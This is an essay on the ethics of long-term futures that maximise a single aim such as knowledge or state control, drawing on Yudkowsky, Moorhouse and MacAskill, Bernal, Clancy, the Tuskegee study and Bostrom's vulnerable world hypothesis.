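Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes a well-known case for a view close to the multiplicative one. Yudkowsky was worried about a powerful AI with an incomplete copy of human values. He imagines a mind that has almost all of those values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

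Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind has the feelings of making a discovery, finding a perfect lover and helping a friend, but never does any of these things. Another makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He concludes that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss alone would make the whole future worthless. He doesn't claim this about every dimension, so anyone who applies his argument to freedom or welfare has to show that they are among the critical ones.

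One objection is that boredom is useful, so any mind without it would lose out to minds that have it. Yudkowsky replies that only part of human boredom is useful. An efficient mind would explore for as long as that was worthwhile, then use the best option it had found for ever. This seems right for a mind with no rivals in a stable environment. A mind that faced competitors and constant change would have to keep learning, although it might still have no interest in novelty for its own sake.

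The mind in Yudkowsky's main example never feels bored, so it has no complaint about its life. If only pleasure matters and amounts of it add up, its future is superb. Most people probably find that future empty, which is some evidence against this view, but someone who already accepts the view can dismiss the reaction as a bias.

### Value as a product of factors

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) measures the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. It sets the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future has a value of 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The paper calls a future with a value of at least 0.5 "mostly great" and one with a value of at least 0.9 a eutopia.

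In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several factors:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average value is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If four factors are 1 and the other is 0.05, the future is worth only 0.05, even though its factors average 0.81.

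Moorhouse and MacAskill call the future worth 0.48 the best feasible one, but their definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. The table uses that definition and shows how much the results depend on the number of factors. A future counts as mostly great here if the product of its factors is at least half that of the best feasible future in the same row.

| Number of factors | Average product | 75th percentile | Best feasible | Mostly-great futures |
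| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

The factors stand for questions that a rich and peaceful civilisation could still get badly wrong, such as how many beings should exist, what makes their lives go well, how varied those lives should be and who gets the resources of other star systems. Many of these questions have no safe answer. For example, if conscious digital minds become possible, a society that treated them as property might wrong most of its population. If it gave them full voting rights, they could soon outnumber everyone else and run the society, which would be a disaster on views that give special weight to human values.

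Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with analogies from ordinary life. Personal wealth roughly follows the distribution expected if many separate factors multiplied together. A person with good health, close friends and plenty of money may also have chronic pain or severe depression, which may leave their overall wellbeing closer to that of an average person than to that of someone for whom everything goes well. This example supports the claim that a single failure can cause a large loss, but not that it can cause the loss of nearly everything, since an average life is still worth a good deal.

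### Happiness machines

One example is a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. How good that future is depends on what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. According to an objective-list theory, things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better in themselves. The two theories support similar choices today, because money, education and health usually help people according to both. They would support different choices in a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings.

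If hedonism is true, the happiness machines are close to ideal, and a future of people with rich and varied lives wastes a huge amount of resources that could have supported more machines. If an objective-list theory is true, the machines may lack almost everything of value, but that also depends on how the goods on the list combine.

Suppose some amount of resources can support either one human life or 1,000 happiness machines, and the list contains pleasure, knowledge, friendship, autonomy and beauty. The human life scores 0.8 for each good, while a machine scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for everything else. (These numbers are invented too.)

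| Theory | One human life | 1,000 happiness machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonism | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| Objective list, goods multiply within a life | 0.33 | 0 |
| Objective list, goods add within a life | 4 | 1,000 |

If the goods simply add up, even somebody who believes in all five should fill the universe with happiness machines. Each machine has only a quarter of the value of a human life, but there are 1,000 times as many of them. Somebody who thinks friendship and knowledge matter can reject that future only by also claiming that no amount of pleasure makes up for their absence, or that further copies of the same life eventually add very little.

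### How far to trust the product

The toy model treats the factors as independent, but the same causes often affect several of them. A society that reasons carefully and settles disputes peacefully may do well on all five, while a cruel dictatorship may do badly. In the extreme case where the five factors always have the same value, and each factor's average is unchanged, the average future is worth about 0.17, more than five times as much as when they are independent, and 13% of futures are mostly great.

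This is less reassuring for a society with a single aim. Such a society takes resources from the other goods to pursue its target, so those factors tend to fall as the target rises.

Goods may also make up for each other. A life with little beauty can be very good if it is full of friendship. Suppose that losing a good completely only halves the value of the future, so that each factor runs from 0.5 to 1. A society that lost one good out of five would keep half the value. A society that had one good in full and none of the other four would keep about 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). So the case against maximising one principle can rest on how many goods such a society leaves out, without assuming that losing any single good would destroy all the value.

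The size of the loss also depends on how the five factors are combined. Their product and their geometric mean rank every possible future in the same order. But a future at the 75th percentile has only about 5% of the value of a best feasible future on the product scale, while on the geometric-mean scale it has about 56% and is mostly great. Both scales give a value of zero when any factor is zero, so that case doesn't settle which scale is right. The answer depends on which gambles one would accept between the 75th-percentile future, the best one and extinction.

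Most people's intuitions about such gambles favour the gentler scale. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, compares a "common-sense utopia" with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. In the utopia, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, nature thrives, and hardly any animals suffer. According to the summary, intuition strongly favours the utopia but is mistaken. The toy model doesn't establish this, because it assumes that the product measures value. The conclusion needs a separate argument about theories of value.

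Another problem is the number of factors. A commenter on the summary points out that if value is extremely fragile, many factors will still be wrong even after a successful reform. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth makes it ten times better but still a near-total failure. The reply in the same discussion is that this would be true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five. A balanced, well-run society that scored 0.9 on every factor would be worth 0.59 with five factors and less than 0.00003 with 100. Nearly every society fails with 100 factors, so the failure of a single-minded one is only a weak objection to it.

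The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, since two of them would multiply to a positive value. Some failures produce something bad as well as removing something good. A society that drives welfare to its minimum may be full of people in pain, and spreading across a galaxy would add to the suffering. The toy model therefore understates the possible harm from aims whose pursuit involves a lot of suffering.

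A future can score low and still be good to live in. On some theories, common-sense utopia has less than a thousandth of the value of a best feasible future, because the best future would be so much larger or better. People in common-sense utopia are still happy, free and far better off than people today. A civilisation devoted to knowledge could likewise miss 95% of the available value and still be a wonderful place to live. Showing that it is a bad place would require describing the lives in it.

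### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best under it, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. More exactly, they consider futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. A theory is fussy if mostly-great futures make up less than about 1% of these. The five-factor toy model, at 0.6%, is fussy by this standard, and the two-factor model isn't.

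On a linear view, the best value a civilisation can achieve is proportional to the resources it controls. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, is the standard example. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because it probably matters a lot what they are used for. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources is likely to be fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses produce far more value than the rest. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such memories are weak evidence about how much value a galaxy could contain. But even without fat tails, a linear view is fussy, since it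 requires a civilisation to use most of the resources within reach.

A bounded view puts a ceiling on value. Whether this makes a great future easier to reach depends on what the ceiling covers. Suppose that x units of good things have a value of x/(x + 1). If the ceiling covers only what humanity does, the first unit gets halfway to the ceiling of 1, and the second adds only a third as much as the first. If the ceiling covers the whole universe, humanity's contribution is added to whatever exists elsewhere. With 1,000 units already present, humanity's second unit adds only about 0.2% less than its first. Value is then almost linear in what humanity does, so the view is fussy again.

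The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. It then matters a lot whether we combine good and bad things before or after applying the ceiling. Suppose common-sense utopia in one star system counts as one unit of good, and a civilisation has 10²² such star systems. One part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system's worth, produces something equally bad.

- If good and bad things have separate ceilings, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.5, so the whole civilisation is worth only about 0.5.
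- If one subtracts the bad from the good first, the civilisation is worth almost 1.

Separate ceilings therefore make the view fussy about tiny amounts of harm. Subtracting harms from goods before applying a ceiling makes it easygoing, but has a strange result. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally intense happiness would cancel out to zero, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then raise total value from 0 to 0.5.

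A commenter on the summary suggests avoiding these sudden jumps by multiplying average welfare by a concave function of population size, a version of a view that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed. The reply concedes this advantage but says that the view would probably make near-term extinction look good. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar complaint about easygoing bounded views in general. If a future's value has no lower bound, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

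"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that easygoing theories occupy a narrow and rather implausible part of the range. But its argument relies on intuitions about strange worlds, such as the one with a million galaxies of misery, while rejecting the intuition that common-sense utopia is close to the best. It isn't obvious that the first kind of intuition is more reliable than the second.

One way to handle uncertainty about which moral theory is right is to average the scores each theory gives a future, weighted by confidence in the theory. If common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, equal confidence in the three gives it about 0.53, which counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every theory. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that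 the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under averaging, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unbounded view more weight, though they call such comparisons between theories "very thorny".

### Why a narrow target doesn't favour balance

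The rarity of great futures doesn't imply that a civilisation should pursue many goods at once. On linear views, one arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. If that arrangement is 100 times as good as the alternatives, a civilisation that divides its resources equally among ten kinds of thing, including the best one, gets about 11% of the available value. A civilisation that pursues only one kind gets all of the value if it picks the best arrangement and 1% if it picks any other.

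A narrow target is therefore a reason to get the aim right, but it doesn't mean that people will miss. *Convergence and Compromise*, the essay that follows *No Easy Eutopia* in a series by the research group Forethought, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

A case for balance needs a theory in which variety itself adds value. Standard theories of population ethics, which rank outcomes with different numbers of people, mostly imply the opposite. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) compares a world of many excellent and very different lives with a world containing the same number of copies of the best one. Raising every life in the varied world to the level of the best would improve that world. It would then have the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so if only welfare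 levels count, the two would be equally good. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world.

The essay proposes a different theory, in which value is concave within each region of a map of possible experiences. A toy version divides the map into a square of nine cells. The value in each cell rises with the welfare that the cell receives, but never reaches 1. Most experiences also contribute to the cells next to their own. A world that repeats one type of experience can affect at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it makes, while a varied world can approach 9. The repetitive world therefore misses at least a third of the possible value. In the full theory, each experience affects only a tiny part of the map, so the loss from repetition could be far greater.

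One of the essay's arguments for valuing variety asks how people would choose to spend an extraordinarily long life. They could relive a single perfect experience for ever, without getting bored, or have a huge variety of wonderful experiences. Most people would probably choose variety, which suggests that avoiding boredom is not their only reason for wanting it. A sceptic can reply that people are so used to variety being useful that they can't imagine a case in which it isn't, and the essay accepts that this may explain part of the intuition.

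The essay relies more heavily on the theory's implications for population ethics. Total utilitarianism implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of extraordinarily good ones. The new theory avoids this because barely good experiences, however numerous, can affect only a limited part of the map. That could persuade someone who doesn't particularly value variety. But the essay acknowledges that it includes this limit largely to avoid total utilitarianism's conclusion, so avoiding it is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

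Even on this view, specialising does little harm on a small scale. The first copies of an experience are worth almost as much as the original, and value levels off only when there are a great many similar ones. A town devoted to research would therefore lose very little, while a civilisation that filled thousands of galaxies with the same kind of life would lose a great deal.

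## Science as the only aim

In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a test of whether knowledge is good in itself. He compared two universes whose inhabitants are equally virtuous and equally happy, but in one of them people understand far more about the laws of nature. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the universe with more understanding is better. Many people agree, and their judgement doesn't depend on the inhabitants using their knowledge.

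Science also has a strong practical record. World life expectancy rose from 56.1 years in 1970 to 72.8 in 2019, and average income almost tripled after inflation, according to figures in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023). Clancy, an innovation economist, assumes on fairly limited evidence that science accounts for about 56% of the gains in life expectancy. He credits it directly with only about an eighth of economic growth in rich countries, though he suspects that permanently stopping science would slow growth dramatically. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that when he began this work, the benefits of science seemed so obvious that he was frustrated when people didn't take them as given.

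Scientists also have a way of finding mistakes in their field. They publish their methods, rivals repeat the work, and false results tend to be rejected. A society devoted to a sacred text or a great leader has no such procedure, so knowledge looks like a safer single aim than most.

Ross's test, however, keeps virtue and happiness equal. It supports valuing knowledge, but we can't use it to decide what to do when more knowledge means less happiness.

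### Three visions

Francis Bacon's unfinished fable *New Atlantis* appeared shortly after his death in 1626. It describes an island whose most honoured institution is a research college, Salomon's House. One of the college's leaders tells a visitor that it exists to discover the hidden causes of things and to extend human power as far as possible. The college has caves three miles deep and towers half a mile high. Twelve of its 36 fellows travel abroad under false nationalities to collect books and experiments. Others breed new kinds of animals and test poisons on them.

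Bacon's island doesn't maximise knowledge. The preface, reprinted in *The works of Francis Bacon, lord chancellor of England*, describes the college's works as "for the benefit of men", and the islanders also care about religion and family life. The fellows decide together which discoveries to publish and swear to keep the rest secret.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal went much further. The title of his book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) refers to three enemies of reason. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) explains the world as the material forces that science helps people overcome, and the flesh as the limits of the body. The devil is human psychology. Bernal imagines people defeating all three by settling space, replacing most of their bodies with machinery and changing what they want.

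Bernal argues that human societies have mostly been ways of cooperating to produce food and comfort. Once everybody has enough, people may "live to think instead of thinking to live". Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, would keep the world running and spend the rest of their time investigating nature. Psychology would help them direct the masses into harmless occupations, with "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". The scientists might eventually leave for space and turn Earth into a human zoo, run so cleverly that its inhabitants wouldn't know they were there for observation and experiment.

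Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening. He was predicting it as much as recommending it, and he admitted that the prospect offends our earliest desires. But he asked whether people should change those desires to suit it. In an earlier chapter, he wrote that future people would probably have discovered that happiness is not an aim of life, and that they would organise machinery for discovery instead of production.

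Anders Sandberg imagines deep thinkers who would gather galaxies into clusters filled with computers. His *What kinds of grand futures are there?* lists more than 10¹⁰⁰ computations among the things that physics appears to allow. The thinkers' interests include culture, spirituality and fields that nobody has yet invented, so a society could maximise deep thought without confining itself to laboratory science. But it would still have no use for matter that supported people who did not want to think deeply.

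### People as research material

A researcher who wants to know how a disease develops without treatment needs patients who go without treatment. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of this kind with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the main facts:

- The study initially involved 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without.
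- Researchers told the men that they were treating them for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and did not obtain informed consent.
- The men received free medical examinations, free meals and burial insurance.
- By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis and was becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it to them.

The Tuskegee syphilis study lasted 40 years, until 1972. One group of men already had syphilis, and the researchers did not deliberately infect anybody, according to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. But some women caught the disease from these men because the men had gone untreated.

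Curing a patient would have ended his usefulness as an untreated case. As penicillin spread, untreated cases would also have become rarer, so each remaining one would have been more useful to the study. Someone who wanted only the data would therefore have had more reason to continue the study once a cure was available.

The researchers' motives were more mixed than that. An encyclopedia article, *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, emphasises the study's racism, its persistence and its lack of scientific value, but an older official history, CDC's *The Tuskegee Timeline*, reports that the researchers began by hoping to justify treatment programmes for Black people. A defender of science can fairly reply that a society maximising knowledge would have abandoned a study that taught it so little. The case is better evidence of how easily researchers can treat people as research material, even in a country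 with many other aims, than of what happens when a society maximises science.

In 1972 an official advisory panel called the study "ethically unjustified" because its results were "disproportionately meager" compared with the known risks to the men. Someone who cared only about knowledge could agree that the results were meagre. Better results would have weakened this objection, but not the objection that nobody obtained the men's consent.

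American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners. Its first rule is that no experiment may go ahead without the subject's voluntary consent, and it also allows subjects to withdraw if they feel unable to continue. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has revised it several times. Under the current version, the search for new knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. A society that accepts this limit can still spend heavily on research, but it isn't maximising knowledge.

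The Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code and eight years after the first version of the Declaration of Helsinki. It ended only when a whistle-blower made it public, according to Georgia State University Library's *U.S. Public Health Service Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. Doctors had been able to read about it since 1936, when the researchers published "Untreated Syphilis in the Male Negro". The ordinary checks of science are meant to catch false results, so a study that nobody should have carried out can still pass them.

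Correcting that kind of mistake requires people who are willing to judge research by other standards. Inayatullah describes seminars in 1999 and 2000 at which scientists and futurists discussed the next thousand years. Many of the scientists agreed that people should challenge religion, but they would accept criticism only of the abuse of science, not of science itself. If a whole society took that view, a whistle-blower would find it much harder to get a hearing.

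### Dangerous discoveries

Research can also harm people who never take part in it. Clancy's main question is whether faster science would still be worthwhile if it helped small groups to engineer deadly viruses. He compares the world as it is with one that stops all science for a year. His basic model makes these assumptions:

- A healthy year of life is worth 2 + ln(y/y₀), where y is average income in that year and y₀ is average income today.
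- A year of science benefits the average person 74 years later. It takes 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 for the technology to spread around the world.
- A "time of perils" begins in about 15 years. From then on, everybody faces an extra annual risk, d, of dying in an engineered pandemic. Stopping science for a year delays this period by a year.
- In any year there is a 2% chance that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. The basic model leaves out any effects of science after that point.

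Clancy explains the central trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild, each of whom would have a lifetime wellbeing of U. An extra year of science means an extra year of peril. If the child dies in that year, the grandchild will never exist, so the expected loss is 2dU. In return, science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. The gain and the loss are equal when

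2dU = (0.00125 + 0.00261) × U

This gives a d of about 0.19%. In the basic model, the break-even risk is slightly lower, at 0.1545%, which would mean about 12 million extra deaths a year in today's population.

Clancy estimates the actual risk using a forecasting tournament that included up to 89 superforecasters (people with good records on short-term questions) and 14 biosecurity experts. In the table, the return is the benefit from a dollar spent on science, divided by the benefit from giving that dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. This return doesn't take extinction into account.

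| Source of forecast | Extra annual risk of death | Return on science | Extra annual risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No time of perils | 0 | 331 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 0.00016% |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 0.02286% |

The returns are smaller under more realistic assumptions about health, and Clancy's preferred figure is about 70. But even the experts' estimate of the risk of death is only a quarter of the break-even level, so the benefits of science easily outweigh its harms if extinction is impossible.

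Extinction matters so much because it would also destroy everything that might come after the period in which past trends hold. Clancy measures the value of that later future in years of the world's present wellbeing. With the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if the later future is worth more than 95 years in the realistic version, or 472 in the basic one. At 95 years, a 0.02286% chance of losing that future is an expected loss of about 0.02 years, roughly equal to the benefit of a year of science in the realistic version. With the superforecasters' much lower risk, the thresholds are about 19,000 and 91,000 years respectively.

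Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. One reason is that people in the tournament who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests that some of their pessimism wasn't specific to AI. The biosecurity experts' median is also uncertain because there were only 14 of them. But Clancy acknowledges that a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could make the future so valuable that the risk of losing it outweighs the benefits of faster science, even if that risk is as the superforecasters estimate.

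In other cases, faster science does no harm or makes people safer. If the dangerous knowledge is already public, a pause would delay the benefits without delaying the danger. Science might also produce defences, and faster progress could then make the dangerous period both start and end sooner. Clancy's conclusion is therefore much more favourable to science than his question might suggest.

Clancy counts only effects on how long and how well people live. A civilisation that maximised knowledge would instead count a death as a loss only when it reduced research, and would count the discovery that caused it as a gain. If a discovery would permanently advance biology but let terrorists kill 1% of the world's people, none of whom contribute to research even indirectly, this civilisation would pursue it. It would take extinction very seriously, because extinction would end research, but it could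 accept a great many deaths short of that.

Bernal was prepared to risk extinction. He predicted that people who know more will dare more and "in daring will risk their own destruction". He considered this experimentation the essential quality of life. A careful maximiser of knowledge would disagree, since a civilisation that destroys itself early will discover much less.

In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that scientific secrets last perhaps five years. If he was right, scientists could not leave only the dangerous parts alone, as Bacon's fellows might. Serious restraint would also mean giving up a lot of useful knowledge, which a maximiser would be very reluctant to do. The same difficulty underlies Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued technological progress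 will probably devastate civilisation at some point unless governance becomes much stronger.

### Who chooses the questions

Most research is neither cruel nor dangerous, but researchers still have to decide what to study. Bernal later argued that governments should plan science to meet social needs. His best-known opponent was Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), Polanyi compares scientists to people doing a giant jigsaw puzzle together. They work fastest if each watches the others and adds a piece whenever they can. If they all waited for one person's orders, they would be hardly any faster than that person alone. He concludes that scientists should choose their own problems based on what others have just discovered.

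Polanyi thought that steering research towards practical goals would only hinder it, because nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses for the theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story supports Polanyi's point about prediction, but it weakens the case for doing research without managing its consequences.

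In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science should seek significant truths, because there are endless truths that nobody has any reason to learn. He argues that what is significant depends on people's interests and curiosity. Anyone who wants to maximise knowledge must therefore first decide how to count it. If every true statement counted equally, Sandberg's galaxy-sized computers could keep adding to knowledge for trillions of years by listing the digits of π.

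Kitcher's alternative is "well-ordered science". He imagines a discussion among people who represent the different outlooks in a society. Scientists first explain what various lines of research might offer, and the representatives learn about one another's needs. The representatives then decide together which results they most want. Experts estimate each project's chances of producing those results, and the group chooses a programme it can afford, leaving out any research that uses immoral methods. Science is well ordered if it does roughly what such a group would have chosen, even if nobody ever holds the discussion.

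Polanyi could reply that experts can't make those estimates. This is a strong objection to planning basic research in detail, since the most important results are often surprises. It is weaker when people already know what they need, such as a vaccine for a particular disease. Clancy describes a study of 107 categories of disease, in which US government research funding roughly followed the number of deaths each category caused in the United States. This pattern resulted from separate decisions by legislators, lobbyists, grant managers and scientists, without any official policy requiring it. Researchers can also change direction quickly. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were about covid-19.

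So research can respond to people's needs without a central plan, but much of the pressure to do so comes from patients and voters who want cures. A society that wanted only knowledge would have no reason to study a common fatal disease before a rare harmless one that was scientifically more interesting. It would also have little reason to shorten the 54 years that Clancy estimates a technology takes to spread around the world, because giving poor people a medicine that already works adds very little to knowledge, even though it may save millions of lives.

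Polanyi's own proposal doesn't lead to this result, which arises when the whole society adopts the scientists' aim. He wanted scientists to pursue knowledge within a free society that also had other aims, and its other institutions could buy medicines and build hospitals.

### Would a wise maximiser protect people anyway?

Defenders of a science-first civilisation can reply that it would treat people well because research depends on them. For this reason, the 100-unit society spent 30 units on welfare, and 10 on freedom where it helped research. Bernal adds that science needs more and more first-rate minds, and that nobody can tell which children will have them, so society has to educate everyone. Large laboratories also need technicians, builders and people to grow their food. People who trust doctors are also more willing to volunteer for studies.

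This reply can even justify strict rules. Researchers are likely to overestimate the importance of their own studies, and those at Tuskegee did great harm and learned very little. A society that wanted as much knowledge as possible might therefore forbid all experiments without consent, because letting researchers make exceptions would lead to too many bad studies and too much distrust. These are good arguments in a society like ours, which has limited foresight and constantly needs talented people. A science-first government that understood them would be far less brutal than the Tuskegee researchers.

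They don't protect everybody, though. Somebody with advanced dementia may have nothing to contribute to research except as a subject. People who want to spend their lives praying or playing the piano are in a similar position if they don't help researchers. The society might look after them to keep its scientists happy, but their care would then depend on how the scientists felt about them.

The protection could also disappear as technology improved. Bernal thought universal education would be needed only until scientists could identify a future genius from an infant or an ovum, or turn any infant into one. Machines might also replace technicians. A rule against experiments without consent would lose much of its purpose if officials could predict very accurately which experiments would be worthwhile. Bernal expected the obstacles to separating scientists from everyone else to weaken over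 time.

Public trust is a weak safeguard too, because people lose trust only when they find out what happened, which took 40 years at Tuskegee. A maximiser could protect its reputation by treating research subjects well or by hiding what it did to them, and it would choose whichever produced more knowledge. The scientists in Bernal's zoo hide the truth so well that they never need to persuade the inhabitants of anything.

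The zoo might be quite pleasant. Bernal imagines that people outside the scientific class would have prosperity, art and religion, and he thinks the arrangement should satisfy both scientists and humanists. But the people in the zoo would not know the truth about their situation or have any control over it. A maximiser of knowledge would keep the zoo only while studying its inhabitants produced more knowledge than the computers it could build from the same matter.

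## State control as the only aim

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade of civil war in England. He argued that people without a government strong enough to frighten them would live in a state of war, even when nobody was fighting. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so it can make sense to attack a neighbour before the neighbour attacks you. Farmers have little reason to plant a field if somebody else will probably take the crop. Hobbes expected no trade, arts or letters under these conditions, and a life that was "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

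If he was right, every other good depends on order. Nobody can claim the same for science, which people lived without for most of history. But needing some order before they can have much else doesn't mean people should maximise it, just as needing air doesn't mean a society should produce as much air as it can.

Hobbes gave the sovereign enormous powers, including control over which doctrines people may teach, but he didn't want to maximise order. He thought the sovereign had to secure the contentments of life as well as bare survival. He let subjects choose their own homes, diets and trades where no law covered the matter, and he thought they owed obedience only while the sovereign could protect them.

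### A black ball in the urn

Technology could make Hobbes's problem much worse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists learned this only by doing the research. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any bright physics student could eventually have worked out how to make a bomb, and governments could hardly have confiscated all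 the glass.

The stronger governance that the vulnerable world hypothesis calls for would take people out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. If they stay in it while technology keeps developing, he means, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely. This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
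- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability.

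| Type | How the technology leads to disaster | Imagined example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
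| 0 | Well-meaning people miss a hidden risk | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet |

The last type is more realistic than the example suggests. In 1954 American scientists expected a new hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons because one form of lithium contributed far more energy than they had calculated.

Threats of punishment would not deal with type 1, because some people might destroy a city regardless of the consequences. If one person in a million would do so, the world contains about 8,000 such people. Huemer (2020) argues that technology is heading in this direction, because tools that are more powerful for good purposes are usually more powerful for bad ones. If the trend continues long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. This extrapolation does not establish how fast defences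 will improve.

Bostrom considers four general responses to a black ball. Stopping technology altogether would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Changing people's motives would help very little against type 1. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce that risk by only 5% or 10%, because for some technologies a single willing person would be enough. That leaves extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them.

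Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everybody wears a tag around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software watches for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, so governments could watch everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output. They would need to build much of it before they knew of a particular threat, because a reliable system would take years to build and a dangerous recipe could spread in days.

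This case for control supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns, and gives a government no reason to assign people's work or punish new ideas. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss this limit. Bostrom declines to say whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers. He admits that a government could use the same cameras against its opponents, and calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be a system that works only with the consent of several independent parties, though he doesn't claim to know whether people would manage this in practice.

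### Making society easy to read

Another problem is that a government that tries to direct everyday life understands very little of it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott points out that officials in a distant capital can't see which fields flood or which families share a well. To collect taxes and raise armies, they introduce permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. These make a society "legible", in Scott's term, by leaving out most of what its members know about it. The simplification does little harm until officials start changing the society to match their records. In the same way, the German foresters first learned to see a forest as a quantity of timber, then planted for timber alone.

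Scott argues that the worst disasters of social engineering need four conditions:

- Officials have made society legible, which gives them the capacity to redesign it.
- They believe in "high modernism", an extreme confidence that experts can plan society scientifically, so they want to redesign it.
- An authoritarian state is willing to use its full power to carry out their plans.
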